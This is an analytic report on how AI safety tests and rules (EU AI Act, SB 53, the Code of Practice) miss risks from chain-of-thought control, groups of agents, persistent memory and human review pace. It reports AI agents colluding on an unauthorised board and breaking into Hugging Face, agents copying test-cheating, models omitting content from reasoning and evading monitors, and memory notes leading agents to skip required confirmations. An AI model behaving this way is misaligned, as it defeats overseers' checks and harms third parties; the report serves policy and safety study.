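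Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers have always tried to lower it, because a model that predicts text better is usually better at most things. draganover collected evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what models can later do without a chain of thought, and suggested that looped designs add to the effect.

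This weakens the Forum's advice to choose architectures that need a chain of thought. Every transformer needs one for some tasks, but those tasks become fewer as models improve, even if the architecture stays the same. A developer could keep its models' opaque serial depth constant for years and still lose the ability to monitor a task that once required written reasoning. A safety case would therefore have to list the tasks for which it assumes the model needs a chain of thought, and someone would have to recheck them for each new model.

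### Control over the written reasoning

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still influence what an overseer reads. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from a well-known test set with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of attempts in which the model followed the instruction.

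All 13 models scored poorly, from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. The researchers also used software to search for prompts to improve control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

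OpenAI took this as good news, with some caveats. Writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, and a model that follows such instructions badly might be better at hiding something when it wants to. The researchers did not know why control was so low, so they could not say whether it would stay low. They proposed using the test as an early warning and promised to publish scores with future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a section on the test in its chapter on monitorability.

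In March, reinforcement learning appeared to reduce models' control over their reasoning, since one open model's control score fell more than tenfold during training. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on the model and the kind of training, but developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

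AISI's December results are consistent with this. 凤凰网科技 reports that its researchers asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, and that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use, without such instructions. In a separate simulation, recent models also avoided detection by a monitor more often than earlier models.

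### Testing monitorability directly

Measuring what a model can do without text, or how well it can control its text, tests readability only indirectly. A more direct test is to give an overseer, usually another model, the chain of thought and ask it a question whose answer the tester already knows. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of such tests, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that they come in three kinds. In the first, the tester secretly changes the prompt and asks the overseer whether it was changed. In the second, the tester asks which steps led to a correct answer. In the third, the overseer has to predict some property of the final response.

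The score multiplies the share of true cases that the overseer catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. An overseer that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for computing the score, so outside evaluators can now run many of the tests.

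These tests come closest to what a safety case needs, but their results apply only to the situations tested. A high score on cases where the model has no reason to hide anything is weak evidence about cases where it does. Further training may raise a low score. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's eventual answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, such as training that compressed it, and all three improved. The method does not train against a particular monitor, a practice that could teach a model to evade that monitor. But making the reasoning more informative does not make it necessary for the task, and a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning could do so again after its next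 round of training.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

Opaque serial depth is the only one of these measures available to a developer choosing an architecture, because there is no trained model to test yet. It is most useful for comparing designs. If a proposed change multiplies the depth by 10,000, a safety team can object before training starts. A provider that wants to class a new model as similarly safe to an old one under the Code of Practice could also compare their depths to show whether the architecture has changed in a way that matters. Benchmark scores would not reveal this.

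To decide whether a safety case may rely on the chain of thought for a particular risk, a tester has to measure how much the trained model can do without text and compare that with the reasoning the harmful act would take. Depth cannot settle this. If the act needs days of expert planning and the model can manage only the equivalent of a few minutes without text, the model will almost certainly have to write something down. If it can manage 40 minutes, the margin is smaller. The mathematics problems are also a poor substitute for tasks that resemble the risk. Perplexity gives an earlier hint, because a developer can measure it as soon as initial training ends.

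Before overseers trust a model's chain of thought, they also need to know how well the model can control what it writes there. The developer should test this after the last round of training, since reinforcement learning can change the result. The outside evaluators who receive chains of thought under the Code would also need the scores to judge how much weight to give a transcript that shows no problems.

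Neither test can replace the other, because a model that needs the text but controls it well can write down its steps and omit their purpose, while a model with no control over its text may not need to write about the plan. Relying on the chain of thought is reasonable only where both scores are low. Korbak and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting.

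Their paper also suggests that a developer who goes ahead with an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card, the public document that accompanies a release. By then the company has paid for training and has a product to sell. A depth calculation would let a regulator ask for the explanation before training starts, when the developer can still change the design.

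## One model: rules and tests that take a single model as their unit

Opaque serial depth describes one network. Most AI rules and tests also cover one model at a time, whether they set a threshold, require a report or assign a score. That makes sense if the public uses the model the developer tested, on its own. But a product may combine several models, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model that pass work to each other. The combination can have abilities or behaviors that no test of a single model would reveal.

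### Legal definitions of a model

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Deciding which computation counts toward "its" training requires knowing where one model ends and the next begins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model gives little help, since it describes one as "an AI model" that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

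California's SB 53, in the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A foundation model is trained on broad data, has a general-purpose design and can adapt to many tasks. The law regulates frontier models, which are foundation models trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

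Because the Californian definition uses the word "system", a lawyer might argue that several models in one product form a single model and that their training should be counted together. This is difficult to argue because the rest of the text refers to "the original training run", and separately trained models each have their own.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the same 10²⁶ figure, and amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress, would write the figure into federal law, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

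SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, which the developer may publish as part of a system card. Benchmarks have no legal definition of a model, but in practice they usually test a single model. The tester connects it to the scoring software and records the result beside its name.

### Modified, distilled and combined models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that modern development methods make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They define "model" broadly, so that a model begins with pretraining, the large first training run that gives it its general abilities, and includes whatever the same provider does to it afterwards.

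A router is software that chooses which of several models answers a request, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The guidelines treat these models as one model if the provider developed them all from one pretraining run, and as several if it pretrained each separately, even when users see one product with one name. The legal classification therefore depends on how the weights were produced, which may have little to do with what the product can do.

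A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Three companies could in turn each add training equal to 30 percent of the original's without exceeding the threshold, though the final model would have had almost twice as much training as the original.

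Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to give the student some of the capabilities the teacher gained in training. Under the guidelines, the student's total includes the computation used to generate private training data, even for examples the developer discarded, but it need not include the computation used to train the teacher. A student that took 5×10²⁴ operations, including the generation of its data, would therefore fall below the EU threshold even if its teacher had taken 2×10²⁶.

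A scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent, can make the model much more useful after training. It doesn't add to the model's training compute, which the European Commission calls an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

### Five models below the threshold

Suppose a provider pretrains five models, each with 100 billion weights, on 10 trillion tokens each. For ordinary large transformers, the Commission's guidelines estimate the training computation C from the number of weights P and the number of training tokens D:

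C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training each model therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60 percent of the EU threshold. The provider gives each model a speciality, such as biology or programming, and puts a router in front of them. Training all five takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, but none of them meets the presumption. If the provider instead averaged the five sets of weights into one model, all of the training would count under the guidelines and the merged model would exceed the threshold.

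Adding up the operations used to train the five models overstates what they can do together. Models trained on similar text learn many of the same things, and a router that picks one model for each question can do no better than the best of the five answers. The group is unlikely to match a single model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations. It may still do better than any one of its members if the models work as a team, with one planning, another writing code and a third checking it. Measuring that gain would require testing the whole team, but the Act's duty to evaluate systemic risks would not apply to this provider.

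The EU has other ways to reach these models. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models has systemic risk under the Act, however little computation its training took. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the tools a model can use and its number of users. If one of the five models could call on the other four as tools, the Commission would have a reasonable argument for designating it.

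Designation still applies to a model, so the Commission would have to choose one of the five or justify designating each. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will, which may be before training finishes. But under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model, and by then the product may have been on sale for months.

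Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising it to 10²⁶ would reduce the overreach but widen this gap, because a provider could then combine five models of 6×10²⁵ operations each, all over today's limit, without meeting the presumption.

### The Hugging Face incident

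In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation. Three investigators from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

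Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also divided the work. One agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

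A test of one agent could not have shown this behaviour, because a lone agent has nobody to take assignments from and no group to fail a task for. Measuring training compute would not have helped either. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes most of the activity to one unreleased model and roughly 5 percent to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand copies of a model require no more training than one copy, so a training-compute threshold cannot distinguish one agent from many.

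The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July, leaving out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The investigators therefore could not compare its behavior in the group with its behavior on the same tasks in real isolation. This makes the incident poor evidence of how much the group changed its members, though it is good evidence of what a large group did.

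### Experiments on cheating in groups

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) made that comparison in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

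Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents from the same model into teams that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

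Part of the apparent group effect came from the team instructions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. An ordinary test of one agent could have found this problem if it had used the wording of the real workplace.

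Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well only if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted.

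Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network and did not control which agents cheated later. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

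The experiments don't justify applying the 94 percent figure to AI agents in general. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But the lone agents and the teams had the same model, weights and rule against cheating, and a score from the lone agents would still have been badly misleading about the teams.

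Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. This takes little work, because many of Vaid's experiments gave a prepared record to a single agent instead of running a live team. A developer could add such a record to an existing test before release. The division of labour in the Hugging Face incident would be much harder to reproduce, since it developed over days among hundreds of agents.

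### Groups in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice also addresses models combined with other models or software. Recital (b) of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues limits that chapter to models, but adds that risk assessment should include, where reasonably foreseeable, "the system architecture" and other software into which the model may be integrated. Appendix 1.3 lists collusion and other interaction with AI models or systems among the sources of risk that signatories must consider. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as tools to monitor incidents and ways to identify models.

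The Code also handles scaffolds better than the threshold does. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if new tools, more computation during use or new integrations undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. A provider that turns a chatbot into an agent may therefore have to assess it again, even though the total training compute has not changed.

Signatories may write one Model Report for models that work together when the risk work on one model "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". This suits a router well, but it is optional, and the whole chapter applies only to models that already have systemic risk. The provider in the example, whose five models are all below the threshold, therefore has no duty under the Code to consider how they interact.

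The rules on serious incidents cover incidents with several models better than their wording suggests. Signatories must report "the model involved in the serious incident", in the singular, and describe the outputs that led to it. But a provider with an incident like the one at Hugging Face could name two models. It would also have to describe the chain of events and the inputs that contributed to the harmful outputs, which in that case would include the messages that agents sent each other.

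### The case for keeping the model as the unit

A model usually has one developer that can be held responsible for it. If a customer builds a team of agents from three companies' models, each company can blame the other two, and the customer may have no access to the weights or training records. A duty attached to the model falls on its developer, which has that access. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a company has more than $500 million in annual revenue and its model exceeds the computation threshold, which is meant to spare smaller firms. Connecting models costs far less than training one, so a rule about combinations could apply to thousands of those firms.

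A developer can also test a model before release, whereas most combinations of models do not exist yet. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting different choices of tools or instructions. A provider can likewise estimate training computation before training begins, and a regulator can check the arithmetic.

Testing individual models can also reveal something about how groups behave. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the same kind of record that led OpenAI's models to cheat, so the difference lay at least partly in the model. But the test has to resemble the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

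All of these are good reasons to make one developer responsible for each model, but they do not justify testing the model only by itself. A provider that sells several models as one product can test the product. A company that runs its own agents in large numbers can assess them together, since it controls every copy and can read what they send each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that took the company as the unit and covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. A customer's team of agents from several companies is harder to cover, because no single party has both the access to assess it and the duty to do so.

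## Clean sessions and fixed weights: tests that assume nothing carries over

Most testers start each task with the model or product in an empty state. They open a new session with a fixed version of the weights, set a task, score the result and wipe the session before the next task. The score is a fair guide to a user's first session with the product, but whether it is a guide to the two-hundredth depends on what the product has kept from earlier sessions.

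### A fresh start for every question

Benchmark software usually sends each question to the model in a fixed template and a single turn. Encarnación and colleagues explain that treating the questions as independent lets testers run many of them and lets others repeat the work. Snorkel AI, a data company, compares the practice to pretending that the model is "amnesic", which lets testers combine all their results into a single number. If the tenth answer could depend on the first nine, that number would mix the model's early and later behaviour.

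Tests of agents last longer, but many of them also reset. One OpenAI test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. An attacking model rewrote an email after every failure, while the defending agent received each version in a "fresh defender context" with no trace of the earlier ones. None of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. Because of the reset, the test doesn't measure how memory would affect the agent's resistance. An agent with a memory might resist better because it could recognise the sender's earlier tricks, or worse because the sender had become a familiar contact.

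### What current products carry over

In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) argues that tests made of independent tasks measure a fixed ability and miss whether an agent improves with experience. The write-up by AI Engineer (2026), which hosted the talk, lists the context window, an external memory and the weights as three places where a system can retain what it learns.

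The context window carries information through one long job. When it fills up, the software has to condense or drop something. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the company's coding agent, Codex, used to summarise its earlier work at that point and now has a new way to preserve and retrieve it. Either method determines what the agent knows days into a job.

Notes or files in an external memory remain after the session ends. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that summarising then becomes a way of changing the system's state. Such memory can also improve performance, which gives developers good reason to offer it. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A test without those files would therefore have understated Fable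 5's ability at the game, and a similar test of a dangerous ability could understate the risk.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message and Slack, so a clean session is unusual for an agent like this.

Memory features are already in wide use, but changes to weights after release are still under research, according to a position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues on systems that keep learning. The start-up Engram wants to write a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, but this doesn't show that such a product is in use. If Engram succeeds, every customer could end up with a slightly different model, and no test before release could cover them all.

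Carrying information forward can also make a product safer. An OpenAI safeguard combines warning signs from separate conversations, which may reveal a danger that no single message shows. A test that resets everything would also miss that protection.

### A failure rate that rises with use

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000 fresh sessions. If pᵢ is the chance of failure in session i, and failures are independent, then:

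P(at least one failure in n sessions) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000 per session, the chance of at least one failure over 200 sessions is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. If accumulated memory instead doubles the rate after every 50 sessions, the four blocks of 50 have rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 10,000, and the chance rises to about 7 percent. Over 400 sessions, the chance is about 4 percent with a constant rate and 72 percent with a doubling rate.

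A fresh-session test gives both assistants the same score, because it measures only p₁. If the tester instead loaded the memory from the first 150 sessions and ran 10,000 trials, the first assistant would fail about once and the second about eight times.

The doubling is only an assumption, and a real product might become safer as it learned its user's habits. Memory also undermines the assumption that sessions are independent, since one bad note can cause the same mistake in many sessions.

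### Measuring the effect of accumulated memory

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counted agents' violations over a long run of 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations increased both for the agent with a memory and for the one without, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The increase therefore did not show that memory was to blame.

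The team's solution was to keep the questions fixed and vary only the memory:

1. Replay the first 200 interactions from a stream of ordinary office work, and let the agent build its memory from them.
2. Save a snapshot of that memory, then do the same for the first 400, 600 and so on.
3. Put the same 40 questions to the agent at each snapshot, in read-only mode so that no question alters the memory.
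4. Put each question to the same model with no memory.
5. Count a violation only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved.

In one of the paper's examples, two emails promised severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The memory software condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

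On streams of interactions from a fictional medical practice and a fictional university registrar's office, violations generally rose as memory grew. Memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent, while one that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Violations still rose when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order. These rates do not show how often violations would occur in ordinary use, because the team chose questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. A random sample of questions showed the same trend at lower rates.

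The second experiment used agents that control a computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The team planted fake credentials on the machine and checked whether they turned up in the agent's answers, files or logs. Each agent had an old note of its own describing a workflow that could expose the credentials. The team varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated history around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens. Violations rose with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. The sample was small (20 workflows), but the result suggests that filtering out harmful content may not be enough to make memory safe, since the added text contained none.

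### How a small permission becomes a standing rule

Notes can also lead an agent to exceed its permissions. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment to an unverified account.

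Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1 percent of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. All the notes came from coding chores, yet they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

The paper distinguishes two errors. The agent makes a writing error if it writes a note that covers situations in which the user's original request does not justify acting without asking, as when "no need to check with me" about one clean-up becomes "do not ask for confirmation". It makes a reading error if it applies a note to situations that the note's wording does not cover.

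In a model-based audit of 599 notes, 93 percent were rated as broader than the user's instruction. When the raw transcript, which cannot overstate what the user said, replaced the note, the rate of unsafe actions in the two models still reached 10 to 60 percent.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that stored memory be minimal, reviewable and revocable. That is sensible, but a reviewer could still approve a harmful note. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

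Another of their experiments is close to a real version of the example with the two invented assistants. Agents spent ten sessions making legitimate repairs to outdated software tests and kept notes. They then attempted ImpossibleBench, coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated, or the increase that its notes caused.

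| Model | Without notes | Effect of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 28 to 30% | up 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 28 to 30% | up 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 28 to 30% | up 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 29% | up 45 points, to 74% |
| Fable 5 | 18% | up 1 point, to 19% |

A fresh-session test would not have distinguished the first four models. Fable 5 shows that a strong model is not necessarily vulnerable to this kind of note, but Fable 5 was vulnerable to another kind. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, its notes led it to report flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 percent without notes.

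Most of the models came from one company, the scenarios were short, and the researchers designed the autonomy tasks to provoke failures. They also loaded the notes automatically, whereas some products retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. Neither this study nor the one by Al-Tawaha and colleagues shows how often memory causes harm in products people use.

### Tests of always-on agents

Before launching dots, OpenAI repeated some of its alignment tests with a simulated clock, a way to wait and a time budget of up to one year. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a warning in 17.2 percent of runs with a four-minute budget and in 15.0 percent with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower figure may reflect less effort. A more basic limit is that the simulated clock can advance by a year without the agent accumulating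 a year's worth of notes.

Another test comes closer to simulating accumulated experience. The agent received a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in one persistent environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Reviewers flagged 8.6 percent of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7 percent with ten. None of the flagged cases was severe. In a typical one, the agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

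Longer chains offer more chances to fail, which explains part of the increase. If the risk per task had stayed constant, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate from 8.6 percent to about 14 percent. The rest of the increase suggests that each task became riskier as the history grew, although two chain lengths are too few to establish a trend.

### When the rules call for another test

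The deadline for updating a Model Report under Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice depends on what has undermined the signatory's case. If the cause is a deliberate change to a model on the market, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after becoming aware of the problem.

Slow drift happens without a release or a decision, as millions of users' notes grow longer while the weights stay the same. A signatory could argue that the model's propensities have not changed, since it would have responded to the same notes in the same way on the first day.

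Drift can still trigger an update in several ways under the Code by Samwald and colleagues. A Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case would stop holding, and Measure 7.6 treats the occurrence of any of them as grounds for an update. For example, a provider could write that its case covers agents with up to 200 sessions of memory. This would make a hidden assumption explicit, and the 201st session would call for a review even if nobody had reported harm. However, the provider writes the list, so it decides whether to include such a limit.

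New research can also be a trigger if it undermines the "external validity" of earlier tests, meaning how well they predict behaviour outside the test. This arguably already applies to a signatory that sells a product with memory but whose case relies on fresh sessions. The signatory could reply that the published experiments covered other models or used artificial tasks, but it would then need some evidence about its own models.

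For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have not changed since the last report;
- it will release a more capable model within a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one for every risk.

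The first exception is the weak point. A provider that checks for change by repeating its fresh-session tests will get the same scores, because resetting the system hides any drift. It may then conclude in good faith that no update is required, which would also excuse it from looking for the drift.

Monitoring after release has a better chance of catching effects that carry over between sessions. Measure 3.5 requires signatories that run their own products to monitor the model in those products, which includes sessions with memory. The Code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points the provider chooses, which can be dates. Neither provision requires the provider to start a test with memory from earlier sessions.

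The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules apply to the whole system, so stored notes fall more naturally within them. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, much as American regulators can approve change plans for medical software.

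On a literal reading, unplanned drift that made a system non-compliant would be a substantial modification, because the definition does not require anyone to have intended the change, though someone would still have to notice it. The exemption may also tempt providers to describe future learning so loosely that almost any drift is covered, but "determined in advance" should mean more than a statement that the system will adapt.

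Article 15(4) addresses one cause of drift by requiring providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. An agent that reads its own overbroad notes has such a loop. But the Act does not define learning, so a provider could argue that a system with fixed weights and a growing folder of notes does not learn.

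### Keeping tests reproducible

The argument for clean sessions is strong. If every test began from a different user's memory, two laboratories would get different scores, and neither could tell whether the model or the memory caused the difference. Failures would be hard to reproduce, and testers would need access to users' private notes.

A clean session does not guarantee identical answers. When Encarnación and colleagues repeated the same prompt under the same conditions, the model gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21 percent of prompts. Reproducibility depends on whether testers can recreate the starting conditions, and an empty memory is only the easiest condition to recreate. The Code's glossary requires consistent results from the same data, code and "model evaluation conditions", which could include a saved memory file.

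The read-only snapshots used by Al-Tawaha and colleagues meet that standard. Another laboratory can load the same file, ask the same questions and reset to the same point after each one. The fake credentials also make scoring repeatable, because software can search for an exact string and nobody has to judge the answer.

Testing from snapshots requires many sessions. A stream of 4,000 interactions with a snapshot every 200 gives 20 starting points, and asking 40 questions at each takes 800 sessions. That is feasible, but 40 questions per snapshot would almost never reveal a failure that occurs 8 times in 10,000. Testers can ask far more questions at a few snapshots, or choose questions likely to cause failures, though the second approach can't measure how common the failures are. They also have to choose a history, and results obtained with a programmer's notes may not predict what happens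 in a medical practice.

In read-only mode, the agent never stores its own mistakes, so the test can't show how they would affect later answers. *MemEvoBench* (2026) runs three rounds and adds each answer to the memory before the next, so a flawed answer can influence later ones. A tester who saves a copy of the memory after every round can still repeat any part of the sequence.

The option that takes the least work is to add a short note to an otherwise fresh session, as Liang and colleagues did. A developer could do this with its existing tests before release, using notes that its own model had written during harmless work. If a model's weights change in use, the tester would also have to save a copy of the weights at each point. The same approach would work for memory stored as activations, but a tester who found a failure could not read the memory to learn the cause.

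## Human pace: oversight, limits and deadlines set for people

Many rules assume that people can keep up with an agent once it is in use, whereas a tester can study a saved copy of its memory for as long as necessary. Some rules assume that a person reviews each action before it takes effect. Others assume that harm builds slowly enough for somebody to report and correct it. Safety tests often also assume that the hours a skilled person would need for a task are the right measure of a model's ability and the risk it poses. A system can break one of these assumptions and satisfy the rest. For example, a person can easily review the work of an agent that sends one email a day, even if each email would have taken a person a month to write.

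### Review before an action takes effect

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Providers will also have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

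Only one paragraph of the article requires people to approve individual results. Under it, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, so a provider can comply without anyone checking each action.

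Agent products often do ask for approval of single actions, though most of them fall outside Article 14. A coding agent may pause before it deletes a file or runs a command, and wait for its user to click "allow". This works well for one user and one agent. Suppose instead that a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which acts every 5 seconds. Each agent acts 720 times an hour, and the group acts 720,000 times. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action gets through 120 an hour, so checking everything takes 6,000 reviewers. The general formula is:

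Reviewers = agents × seconds per review ÷ seconds between actions

That is six reviewers per agent at any moment. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 hours, the company would need to employ 25,200 reviewers. The numbers are invented, but the size of the group of agents is realistic, since about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

The formula assumes that the agents keep up their pace while the reviewers work. If each action must be approved before it is taken, each agent acts once every 35 seconds instead of every 5, and a reviewer spends 30 of those seconds on the action. About 857 reviewers would then be enough, but the group would complete only about 103,000 actions an hour, a seventh of its earlier output. Full review is therefore possible, but a company that requires it will be slower than a competitor that does not.

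Checking a random 1 percent of actions at full speed would take only 60 reviewers. They would have a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular harmful action, and a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one step of a harmful 50-step plan. They would also have to recognise that step as part of the plan, and by then the step would usually have taken effect.

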